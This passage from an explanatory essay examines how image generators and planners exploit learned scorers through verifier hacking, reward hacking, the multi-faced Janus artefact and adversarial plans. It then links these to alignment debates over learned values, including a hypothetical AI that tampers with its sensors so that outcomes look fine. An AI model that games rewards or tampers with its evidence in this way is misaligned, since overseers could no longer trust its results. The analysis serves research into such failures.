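Choosing pictures for beauty made them fit the prompt slightly less well, while choosing for fit made them slightly less attractive. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". On a second benchmark, which checks details such as colour and texture, selecting with the Aesthetic verifier lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. Still, the language model preferred every selected set to the unselected pictures. With about 96 candidates per prompt, a one-in-a-million flaw would appear for only one prompt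 in 10,000, so we should not expect such a test to find many such flaws.

The overfitting was worse on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues chose the samples that a classifier assigned most confidently to the intended category. The Inception Score rose, but the pictures became less varied as the search grew, because the classifier scores each picture separately and can't detect similarities between them. Two other kinds of search, which stay close to noise or half-finished pictures already tried, reduced variety less.

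Combining verifiers has helped elsewhere too. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compared eight verifiers and found that each did best on its own measure, while the combination had the best average rank. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) saw the least hacking with ImageReward and with a large model that answers questions about pictures. But a combination cannot catch a flaw that all its members miss. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used scorers share a weakness in detecting structural artefacts. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests using search results to find a verifier's weaknesses and train a better one, which would restore the correction that GAN training has.

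### Searching the generator's inputs

A search can produce abnormal pictures even when every picture comes from a generator. Best-of-N draws random inputs, but other methods adjust the diffusion model's starting noise by following the gradient of the score back through the model. The adjusted noise may be something that random sampling would practically never produce.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion for a fly and used Direct Noise Optimization to raise the picture's Aesthetic score. The score went up, but the picture no longer showed a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, the method produced almost black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. Direct Noise Optimization already limits how unusual the noise can become, but they found that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images. Their own method adds a penalty that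 estimates how far the distribution of output images has moved from the model's usual one. In a study with human judges, it beat Direct Noise Optimization in 80 percent of comparisons.

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a different fault in the same method. In one example, 30 steps raised a preference score from 21.8 to 25.1 while unnatural noise spread through the fine texture. Their remedy, which resembles the components of *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, is to split the starting noise into broad and fine patterns and search only the broad ones, without using gradients. In each round, they draw candidates, generate and score their pictures, and centre the next round on the best.

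Ye and colleagues checked for hacking by optimising one score and measuring four others. The other scores were generally higher than with the competing methods, so the gains probably did not come only from exploiting the optimised score. The check would miss any flaw that none of the five scores penalises, and scores of this kind often fail to penalise structural artefacts.

The table compares the outcomes of these searches.

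| How people search | What they get | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent on pixels | Usually noise-like patterns with high scores | The picture rarely shows the subject |
| Ascent at many sizes, with random shifts and noise | Recognisable pictures from CLIP (*Direct Ascent Synthesis*) | Written captions, uneven quality, some unsuitable CLIP models |
| Ascent on an adversarially trained classifier | Recognisable animals and objects (Santurkar and colleagues) | Misleading visible cues, poor results with some robust classifiers |
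| Ascent on a classifier trained on earlier search results | FID close to that of good generators (Yin and colleagues) | Lower accuracy, unknown behaviour under other searches |
| Rejection sampling with a discriminator | Fewer bad samples with little loss of variety (Azadi and colleagues) | Many discarded samples, inexact correction |
| Best of N samples | Better pictures on average (Ma and colleagues) | Less variety, a bias towards the verifier's taste, rare flaws when N is very large |
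| Gradient search over a generator's noise | Very high scores (Zhai and colleagues) | Missing subjects, unnatural texture |

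## Guidance and reward training

Most modern image generators use guidance, and many developers also train the model further towards pictures that a reward model scores highly, so users rarely see plain samples from a model of the training images. These generators both imitate and optimise, unlike the StyleGAN that made Grace's faces. Whether the optimisation produces strange pictures depends on how strong it is and how tightly the imitation constrains it.

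### Classifier guidance

Suppose a diffusion model has learned the density p(x) of photographs of all kinds, and someone wants a dog. Let y stand for the label "dog" and p(y|x) for the probability that a classifier gives this label for an image x. By Bayes' rule, the density of dog pictures is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x). Classifier guidance raises the second factor to a power w:

target density ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w

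Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

guided score = ∇ ln p(x) + w · ∇ ln p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced the method. The classifier has to be trained on noisy images because it is applied to partly denoised images during sampling.

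At w = 0 the label has no effect, and at w = 1 the target is dogs in their natural variety. Higher values shift the target towards unmistakable dogs. If two pictures are equally common and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being a dog, the clearer one is 1.5 times as likely under the target at w = 1, about 5 times at w = 4 and about 58 times at w = 10.

Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. They asked whether guidance improves Inception Score and FID only because it fools networks like the ones used to compute those scores. Yet pictures guided towards "dog" look like dogs, while plain ascent on a classifier's score usually gives noise. One reason is that the diffusion model keeps pulling the picture back towards the data. Another is that a probability cannot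 exceed 1. If the classifier gives an ordinary dog photograph 0.9 and a meaningless pattern 1, guidance with weight w = 4 favours the pattern by a factor of only 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5, so a pattern that was extremely rare before guidance is still extremely rare in the target distribution.

The quality of the classifier still matters. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one. Human raters compared pairs of pictures made from the same label and random seed, and clearly preferred the ones guided by the robust classifier.

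### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans removed the classifier altogether. For a fixed label, Bayes' rule makes p(y|x) proportional to p(x|y)/p(x), so the gradient of its logarithm is the difference between two scores that a diffusion model can learn:

guided score = s(x) + w · (s(x|y) − s(x))

Here s(x|y) is the score for images with the label or prompt y, and s(x) is the score for images in general. One network learns both because training removes the label from a random share of the examples. When the guidance weight w is above 1, each sampling step uses a score that lies beyond s(x|y), in the direction away from s(x).

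Neither kind of guidance samples exactly from the target density. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) explains that noising the target density gives a different result from raising the already noised densities to a power. The guided scores at different noise levels therefore do not belong to one consistent denoising process. Samples can overshoot, whole kinds of picture can be missing from the output, and colours can become oversaturated.

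When Dhariwal and Nichol scaled the classifier's gradient by a factor greater than 1, precision and Inception Score rose while recall fell. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) show a similar trade-off with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. When they asked for a cat wearing ski goggles in the snow without using guidance, the pictures were varied but badly made, and they fitted the prompt poorly. Guidance corrected both faults but made the pictures more alike and gave them a distinctive low-detail look.

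### Why guidance removes broken images

Guidance improves the quality of pictures as well as their match to the prompt, and the better match does not explain the better quality. To find the reason, Karras and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a toy dataset of points in a plane, where two classes form thin, branching shapes. The model put many samples outside the branches. The researchers argue that in a model of photographs, such samples would be unrealistic and broken images.

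One explanation for the stray points is the training objective, which, like maximum likelihood, leads a network with limited capacity to spread its density too widely. Guidance at w = 4 removed these points but also emptied some of the branches.

In their account, the strays disappear because the network learns the unlabelled score less well. That task covers every class at once and gets only a small share of the training. For one ImageNet model, FID was 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. The density learned without labels is more spread out, so the ratio p(x|y)/p(x) tends to fall as a picture moves away from the data. Guidance moves the picture in the direction that raises this ratio, which brings it back towards the data.

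If this is right, a model should also improve when guided by a worse copy of itself given the same label. Karras and colleagues call this autoguidance. On the toy data, it removed the strays and kept all the branches, and *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) later found the same pattern. To test this on photographs, Karras and colleagues damaged a good ImageNet model by randomly switching off 5 percent of its units, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. A copy with 10 percent switched off had an FID of 15.00. Guiding the first damaged model away from the second brought FID back to 2.55.

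This implies that pictures made by imitation alone are malformed more often than the guided ones most people see. The good anatomy in a commercial generator's portraits is therefore weaker evidence for Grace's view of imitation than it appears. But autoguidance finds many of the errors by comparing two models trained to imitate, without any recogniser of dogs or faces.

Simply lengthening the score vectors does not work as well. Karras and colleagues report that it tends to produce oversimplified details and monotone texture. This fits Karczewski and colleagues' finding that the images with the highest probability density under a diffusion model are cartoonish or blurred.

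### The reward-tilted distribution

Guidance changes how a model samples, while reward training changes the model's weights. Developers first train a reward model r on pairs of pictures between which people have chosen. In the usual Bradley-Terry form, the predicted probability that people prefer picture a to picture b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

A difference of 10 in reward corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The developers then train the generator to raise the average reward, often with a penalty for leaving the original model. With p for the original model's distribution and q for the new one's, the goal is to maximise

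E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q∗(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the goal gives β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q∗). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is at its best, zero, when q equals q∗. The ideal result is therefore the original distribution tilted towards high rewards. Classifier guidance aims at the same kind of distribution, with ln p(y|x) as the reward and 1/w as β, but most reward models have no ceiling like the classifier's.

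A modest change in the penalty can turn a model that is nearly always fine into one that is nearly always wrong. Suppose one in a million pictures from the original model has a flaw that makes its reward 10 too high, and all other pictures have equal rewards. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the flawed pictures' weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they make up about 2 percent of the output. At β = 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and they make up over 99 percent. The output is evenly split near β = 0.72.

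The penalty explains the sudden change. Producing only the flawed pictures gives a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is therefore 13.8, which exceeds the gain of 10, but at β = 0.5 it is only 6.9, which does not. The penalty would be infinite for a picture that the original model could never produce. Like best-of-N selection, the penalty protects more strongly against flaws that were rarer in the original model.

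A real training run may never reach this optimum. McAllister and colleagues' longest runs generated about 864,000 pictures, so a one-in-a-million flaw might not appear in any of them. Training is more likely to exploit flaws that vary by degree. If slightly brighter colours earn a slightly higher reward, each round can make the model's colours a little brighter.

Developers can also aim for the tilted distribution during sampling, by following the gradient of a reward. Doing this exactly requires the average of exp(r/β) over all the finished pictures that a half-noised one might become. Practical methods estimate the average from a few of them, often only one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove in *Are we really tilting?* that this shortcut overshoots even when the data follow a bell curve and the reward just falls with squared distance from a chosen point. If the data have variance v,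 the variances after guidance are

exact tilt: v / (1 + 2v/β)
one-sample estimate: v · exp(−2v/β)

When v equals β, the exact tilt keeps a third of the variance and moves the average two-thirds of the way to the chosen point. The shortcut keeps only about 14 percent of the variance and moves the average about 8 percent beyond the point. Using more samples helps only slowly. This reward has no flaw to exploit, so some of what people blame on faulty reward models may come from the sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy weakens the push while much of the picture is still undecided. They report that it also reduced the problem in FLUX.1 pictures guided by ImageReward.

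### What reward-trained generators drew

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compared several rewards on Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece. Training with HPS, a model of human preferences, led to vivid backgrounds and colours so strong that the pictures looked unreal. Rewarding pictures for containing the requested objects led to simpler scenes with those objects in the middle.

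Every reward also left structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. The colours are merely garish, and the rackets and limbs are near misses that ordinary diffusion models also make. The bear-headed figure is stranger, but both of its parts are easy to recognise, so it is not alien. The paper plots the HPS run only up to step 1,200, because its measurements collapsed soon afterwards. Pictures from after such a collapse would be a better place to look for alien failures.

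The rewards did little to discourage these errors. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of pairs, about the same as guessing. The figure was 42 percent for an aesthetic scorer and 68 percent, with ties counted as half, for ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models.

On the larger version of Janus-Pro, training with HPS raised an AI judge's rating for beauty from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its rating for realism from 0.55 to 0.47. On the smaller version, which started with lower ratings, the same training raised both, so whether a reward helps or harms realism can depend on how good the model already is.

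Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap with human judges in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, a standard method that makes a group of pictures for each prompt and reinforces the sampling steps behind the better ones. The reward was PickScore, another model of human preferences. The average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, yet people judged the pictures' quality lower than before training. Rewarding legible text raised lettering accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91 but made the pictures less attractive.

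A larger reward model does not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one on about five million human votes. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but one AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 51 percent of comparisons, and a second AI judge did so in 42 percent. For Ideogram 4, a stronger model, the figures were 27 and 29 percent. The FLUX.2 pictures stayed attractive but increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

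Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of a model trained on a better mixture of rewards and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text that nobody had asked for, for instance on a napkin, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt named another style, such as that of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. Producing a cinematic photograph instead of a storybook drawing is a failure to follow instructions, but the resulting image is not at all alien.

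McAllister and colleagues found patterns closer to those that a search on pixels produces. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on PickScore combined with a language model's judgement of whether the picture matched the prompt. After long training, grid-like patterns spread over the pictures, faded and came back. The worst examples, which the researchers picked by hand, were very disturbing but still recognisable as a tractor in a field and a cottage in a meadow.

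They think the reward penalised the grids only weakly. In ordinary training, the data constrain every aspect of the picture, but in reward training, anything the reward doesn't measure can drift. Flow-GRPO makes this worse because its updates contain a lot of random motion that doesn't affect the reward. An artefact of reward training can therefore be either something the reward model scores highly or damage it doesn't detect.

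Reward training also makes pictures more alike. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes nearly identical characters seen from similar angles, and attributes this partly to rewarding each picture separately. The gwern.net page *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions "the Midjourney look" and notes that casual users miss the loss of variety because it shows only across many outputs. Each picture may be faultless, as with the GAN images of churches that left out people.

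### Which remedies worked

Mao and colleagues tested a penalty for departing from the original model. With it, PickScore reached only 21.84, barely above its starting value, and the pictures looked worse than those from their own method. They say that a strong penalty stops the training from achieving much, while a weak one does not prevent reward hacking.

Combining rewards helps when their biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that individual reward models were biased in brightness, composition and colour, and that averaging several gave more balanced results. In the Janus-Pro experiments, however, combining HPS with an object detector removed neither the oversaturation nor the structural errors.

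A reward aimed directly at artefacts did better. The same researchers asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained artefacts, and automatically refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. The resulting score was higher for the clean picture in 80 percent of their test pairs. Adding this score to HPS when training the larger Janus-Pro raised the realism rating to 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the untrained model, but reduced the gain in beauty.

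Ban and colleagues added checklists. A language model split each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and another model answered them for every picture. This led to a different kind of reward hacking. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the image generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse presumably made it easier to answer "yes" to a question about toys. They used a second checklist to penalise such additions, but only for prompts that left little room for invention.

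To discourage garbled text and unwanted photorealism, they removed any positive preference reward from a picture if a detector found either fault, but gave no reward for avoiding them. When they instead rewarded the model for passing the detector, which gave it another score to exploit, its win rate against the original fell from 63 to 53 percent.

The vetoes reduced the faults they targeted but did not raise the overall win rate. The best FLUX.2 model came from averaging the weights of two models, one trained with vetoes and one without. In blind public votes, it scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. People preferred the reward-trained model once its developers had blocked the main ways to raise the reward without improving the images.

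McAllister and colleagues kept the reward but changed the training method. They generated two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise and moved the model towards the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference. This removed much of the random motion in Flow-GRPO's updates. Training was faster, and they never saw the grid patterns, even after equally long runs.

### A discriminator as the reward

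A fixed reward model keeps its errors, as a frozen discriminator does, so Mao and colleagues keep training theirs. They train the generator on the reward model, PickScore, until the generator's pictures score higher on average than a set of good reference pictures. They take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain part of PickScore to give the reference pictures high scores and the generator's pictures low ones.

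Their generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but human judges preferred its pictures to Flow-GRPO's for quality 70 percent of the time. Models with nearly equal rewards can therefore differ clearly in picture quality. The method did not remove every bias, because people still rated the quality of its pictures below that of the original Stable Diffusion 3.

Results improved when Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a discriminator built on DINO, a network that learns general visual features from unlabeled images. They froze DINO and trained only a small classifier on its features, updating it ten times for each update of the generator. The classifier scored both the whole picture and random patches of it. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's for beauty, quality and fit to the prompt, with a 72 percent win rate for beauty.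 The reference pictures were good outputs from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than photographs, so the model was trained to resemble another model's work.

The resemblance to GAN training is exact in one respect. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to write a discriminator in terms of a reward R:

D = (e^R/Z) / (e^R/Z + q)

This is the formula for the ideal discriminator with e^R/Z in place of the data density p. If training succeeds, R equals ln p plus a constant. The generator's loss is the average of ln((1 − D)/D), which equals ln q − R + ln Z. Minimising this loss raises the reward, while the ln q term penalises concentrating on a few outputs. Without that term, the generator would do best by producing only the picture with the highest density.

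*AdvDMD* (2026) uses a discriminator to reward generators that need only a few sampling steps. The discriminator scores noisy, half-finished pictures, so the generator gets a reward at each step, not just at the end.

### Score distillation and the many-faced head

Score distillation is a search against a frozen diffusion model. Ben Poole and co-authors introduced it in 2022 with DreamFusion, which makes three-dimensional objects from text although its diffusion model has learned only from flat pictures. The search adjusts the object's shape and colours:

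1. Render the object from a random camera position.
2. Add random noise n to the rendered picture.
3. Ask the diffusion model for its guess f at the noise, given the prompt.
4. Change the object so that this view moves in the direction n − f.
5. Repeat from another position.

If the model's noise estimate at a pixel is higher than the true noise, the estimate includes part of the rendering, and the step removes that part. On average, the steps move each view towards a higher density under the model. DreamFusion also needed a guidance weight of about 100, while ordinary sampling often uses less than 10. Its objects tended to be smooth, oversaturated and similar to one another, as we would expect from a search for high-density images under strong guidance.

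The best-known failure is an animal or person with several faces, which developers call the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. Photographs of people usually show their faces, so the model pulls even a view of the back of the head towards a face. No step checks the whole object, so each view may look like a normal portrait while the complete head has a face on each side. This is among the most monstrous results that image models produce, but it comes from a frozen model that imitates ordinary photographs, and a viewer still recognises it as a head.

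In 2023, Zhengyi Wang and co-authors improved the method with ProlificDreamer, which trains a second diffusion model on the object's renderings as the object changes. This model's guess f₂ replaces the random noise in step 4, so each view moves in the direction f₂ − f. This shifts the renderings from how they look now towards how they should look according to the frozen model. The object stops changing when the two models' guesses match, whereas the original method kept pushing towards higher density.

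The second model allowed guidance of normal strength and gave more natural colours, finer detail and more variety. It does not reliably prevent extra faces, because both models still evaluate one view at a time. To reduce them, developers add phrases such as "back view" to the prompt or use diffusion models trained on several views of the same object. Distribution matching distillation, which *AdvDMD* combines with its discriminator, also subtracts one model's predictions from another's to train fast image generators.

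### Faces from a model that has never seen one

Soares's defender predicted that a face recogniser could hardly guide a diffusion model to produce good faces if the model had been trained on every kind of image except faces. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The formula for guidance supports the prediction if the model gives faces a low enough probability. Suppose the recogniser gives ordinary pictures without faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a face. At w = 10, guidance can then multiply the ratio of faces to these pictures by at most 10³⁰. That would be plenty if the model drew a face once in a billion samples, but far too little if it drew one once in 10¹⁰⁰ samples.

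The recogniser would also favour any common picture that it misclassified as a face. A wall clock or the front of a car might be far more probable under the model than a human face, so a small error in the recogniser could make such pictures the most common output.

One of the closest real cases is Bau and colleagues' church generator, which could not reproduce large human figures even when researchers searched for them. Wulff and Torralba mention a car produced by a StyleGAN trained on faces, which suggests the opposite, but the kind of search that produced it has far more freedom than ordinary sampling.

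Dandapanthula and Boffi give a reason to expect failures even when the wanted pictures are present. They considered data in two equal, separate clusters, with a reward that is constant within each cluster but higher in one. If the difference in reward were large, exact tilting would draw from the higher-reward cluster almost every time. The practical sampler drew from it only half the time, because a constant reward has no gradient to guide it. A recogniser that gives equally low scores to everything unlike a face would have the same defect.

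The strongest evidence against the prediction is that Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable animals with an adversarially trained classifier. A robust face recogniser might therefore supply much of what the diffusion model lacks, although starting from seeds fitted to photographs of the right category helped their search. The prediction is probably right for an ordinary recogniser, but a robust one would probably produce a crude though recognisable face.

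## From faces to plans and goals

Grace was mainly concerned with AI systems that act, and she offered faces as evidence that such a system could learn human values closely enough. The argument over whether a machine can safely take its goals from a trained recogniser also began with faces, about twenty years before her essay.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into far more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them. Hibbard warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother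 values each child.

Yudkowsky saw a different danger. He predicted, in a message that Hibbard (2003) answered on a mailing list, that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the recogniser just as well as people, and that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to make them. In a draft book chapter three years later, he replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy.

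Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than people and would not be fooled by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the prediction contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine runs the code it is given, even if the programmers meant something else. He argued that nobody would train a weak machine to reject molecular smiley faces, because it could not yet make them, and that once it could, it would be too late to correct the machine.

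Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. GAN training keeps a discriminator accurate in a similar way, but the generator can make thousands of mistakes for the discriminator to train on without doing harm. Yudkowsky argues that the machine's first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

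Yudkowsky later made a more general argument in *Magical Categories*. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and a vast number of ways to sort them fit any set of labelled examples, so which one a system learns depends on how it generalises. He added that even a flawless concept of a smile would not be safe, because a superintelligence could wire someone's face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

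Image models have weakened the counting argument, because trained networks generalise in fairly consistent ways. For example, two networks that Guth and colleagues trained on separate photographs gave nearly identical densities. But searches of frozen recognisers often found noise with a high score, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. Neither result bears on the permanent smiles, because the recogniser makes no mistake in that case.

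### Learning a concept and pursuing it

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

- A system can learn a concept, meaning that it classifies ordinary new cases correctly.
- The learned concept survives being maximised, meaning that whatever scores highest is still a real example.
- The system will pursue the concept, meaning that it chooses actions to bring examples about.

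Grace's faces are good evidence that systems can learn complicated concepts. Searches of classifiers and discriminators test whether the images they score highest still fit the concept, and the results have depended on how the model was trained and what kind of search was used. Images provide almost no evidence about which goals a system would pursue. A generator that can draw both smiles and frowns has no preference between them, and a person can understand honesty very well and still commit fraud. One commenter in the 2022 discussion assumed that a superintelligent system would have a good model of human values, and doubted only that it would care about them.

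Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, made a similar point in a reply to Grace. They wrote that a system might know it was not doing what people wanted, but that this would not help unless developers could direct it to use that knowledge.

They also explained which errors a value function can survive. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and V(s) the learned estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s′ has the highest estimate and s∗ the highest true value, then

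U(s′) ≥ V(s′) − ε ≥ V(s∗) − ε ≥ U(s∗) − 2ε

Choosing by the estimate therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best option, and small errors of this kind are harmless, as Grace expected. But Jenner and Treutlein expect the estimate to be nearly perfect in situations people understand and badly wrong in a few others, such as when a system has tampered with its sensors so that everything looks fine. The average error could then be tiny even if the highest estimate went to a case of tampering.

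A face generator avoids this test because it samples, whereas a value function has to rank whatever a search finds. Jenner and Treutlein therefore argue that the faces show only that AI can sample well from an existing distribution. They add that the image a discriminator rates most face-like is not a face, which is probably true of a standard discriminator.

### Planners that sample

Another commenter replied that planners can sample too, and pointed to diffusion planners. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called Diffuser. It was meant to avoid a known problem with the usual approach, which trains a network to predict the results of actions and then searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. The search exploits the network's mistakes, so the plans often resemble adversarial examples.

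Diffuser treats a whole plan as if it were a picture. Each column of a grid holds a robot's state and action at one moment, and the network learns to remove noise from grids that record past behaviour. To act, it works as follows:

1. Fill a grid with random noise.
2. Remove a little of the noise, and shift the plan in the direction that raises J, a second network's prediction of the total reward.
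3. Set the first state in the grid to the robot's actual state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains.
5. Carry out the plan's first action, then make a new plan.

This is classifier guidance with a reward in place of a label. A guidance scale sets the strength of the push in step 2.

Diffuser averaged 77.5 points on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 51.9 for a network that copied the recorded behaviour. The best rival methods scored slightly higher than Diffuser. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as the predictor inside a conventional search, it did no better than random. As with CLIP, the result depended on the kind of search.

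The commenter concluded that Soares's "maximally-facelike" image was the wrong comparison, because a malformed plan would fail without doing much harm. The dangerous case would be a superb generator paired with a poor judge of outcomes, which the commenter compared to asking for a happy person and getting a realistic picture of a corpse. This is a good objection to treating strangeness as a sign of danger, but it doesn't resolve Jenner and Treutlein's worry, because a competent plan to tamper with sensors is the sort of plan a poor judge would approve.

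### Turning up the reward

Without guidance, a diffusion planner generates plans like those in its training data. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes the guidance scale as controlling a trade-off between following the reward and keeping the plan realistic.

Strong guidance can push a plan off the data altogether. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, proved that a plan close to the data moves further away on average, for small enough steps, if

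d · (F − C) > R/2

Here d is the plan's distance from the data, F is the strength of the outward push from guidance, C is the greatest strength of the learned score, and R limits the effect of random noise. In one maze, an earlier method tried to avoid both the walls and a forbidden circle, but its path went through the circle. The paper's method groups recorded states into clusters, removes the unsafe ones and finds the best-scoring route through transitions that occur in the data. Diffusion then fills in the short stretches between clusters. This raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 40–50 percent to 98 percent. Finding the route is itself an exact search for the best score, but every available link comes from recorded behaviour.

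Guidance can also push by the wrong amount. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that J learns the average reward of the plans a half-noised one might become, whereas exact guidance needs the logarithm of the average of exp(reward). Suppose a half-noised plan will earn 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Then

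learned value: 10p
exact value: ln(1 − p + p · e¹⁰)

The exact value rises about 96 times as fast as the learned one when p is 0.001, but only a fifth as fast when p is 0.5. The planner therefore pushes too weakly towards a good plan that is still unlikely, and too hard once the plan is fairly likely. Lee and Choi proved that for some half-noised plans, the error in this push grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of values in the plan, so longer plans are at greater risk.

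In Lee and Choi's tests, some of Diffuser's plans went straight through maze walls, which made them recognisable as paths but useless. The plans apparently had to satisfy only a start and a goal, so some of the crossings were probably ordinary approximation errors. Lee and Choi's remedy compares each unfinished plan with similar recorded ones and removes any variation that the recorded plans do not share. In the largest maze, this raised the score from 123.0 to 151.9.

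Other planners don't use the gradient of J. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) trains the diffusion model on plans labelled with their total reward, then generates a plan conditioned on a high total. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) includes a method that samples many plans and selects one using a critic, a network that predicts reward. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) warns that the selected plan may begin with a step the robot cannot carry out.

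Choosing among samples can fail badly. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) tested the robot controller MolmoAct2 on four sets of tasks, with a critic choosing the best of N proposed actions. As N grew, the critic's predicted advantage kept rising while the robot's success collapsed. Using more than four candidates did not improve success on any task. With images, best-of-N selection protected well against one-in-a-million flaws, but this critic must have overrated actions that were far more common than that. The same critic worked well when it made only small corrections to the controller's usual behaviour.

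*VPFlow* (2026) reports a milder version. More search generally helped, but on some datasets success peaked and then fell while the predicted advantage kept rising. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied conventional searches through world models, which are networks that predict the consequences of actions. Some searches ended in adversarial plans that the models could not detect, and restricting actions to a permitted range removed only some of these plans.

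The remedies also resemble those for images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the world model on trajectories its own planner produces, much as a GAN's discriminator trains on its generator's latest pictures. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) applies one guidance method to both image generators and robot controllers. The comparison between pictures and plans therefore holds in practice, at least for small systems in simulated tasks.

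### One error in a quadrillion

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation in 2022. Fernandez thought the argument from faces was one of the essay's strongest parts, while Erdil thought it was one of the weakest, although he was less worried about AI than Grace was.

Erdil argued that good average performance does not limit the damage from the worst case. If a face generator fails once in a quadrillion images, nobody is hurt, and its developers can correct it after seeing the failure. If one failure of a system could be catastrophic, its developers might not get that chance. A million copies of an AI system, each making ten decisions a second, would make a quadrillion decisions in a little over three years. To be 95 percent confident from testing alone that the failure rate was below one in a quadrillion, developers would need about three quadrillion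 trials without a failure.

Fernandez replied that even one bad action in a million would be very good news to people like him, who had expected most superintelligent systems to aim at a worthless future. Erdil said that people would run many such systems on many decisions, so something would eventually go wrong. These positions are compatible, since a system that makes rare mistakes is far better than one with a bad goal but may still not be safe enough if a single mistake is irreversible.

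They agreed that people can judge almost any picture of a face but cannot reliably judge a plan. Fernandez gave the example of guarding a diamond, where the room may look exactly as it should even though the diamond is gone. He suggested training a system to give high scores only to worlds that people confidently agree are good. Erdil replied that the system could then propose worlds that people confidently but wrongly judged to be good. Fernandez concluded that Grace had moved the problem from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to reveal the information it has about an outcome.

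In Nightingale and Farid's experiment, participants could see that every picture showed a face, but they could not tell which faces belonged to real people, because that depended on where the picture came from. Similarly, whether a plan is good depends on consequences that a reviewer may not be able to see at the time.

### Doing better than people

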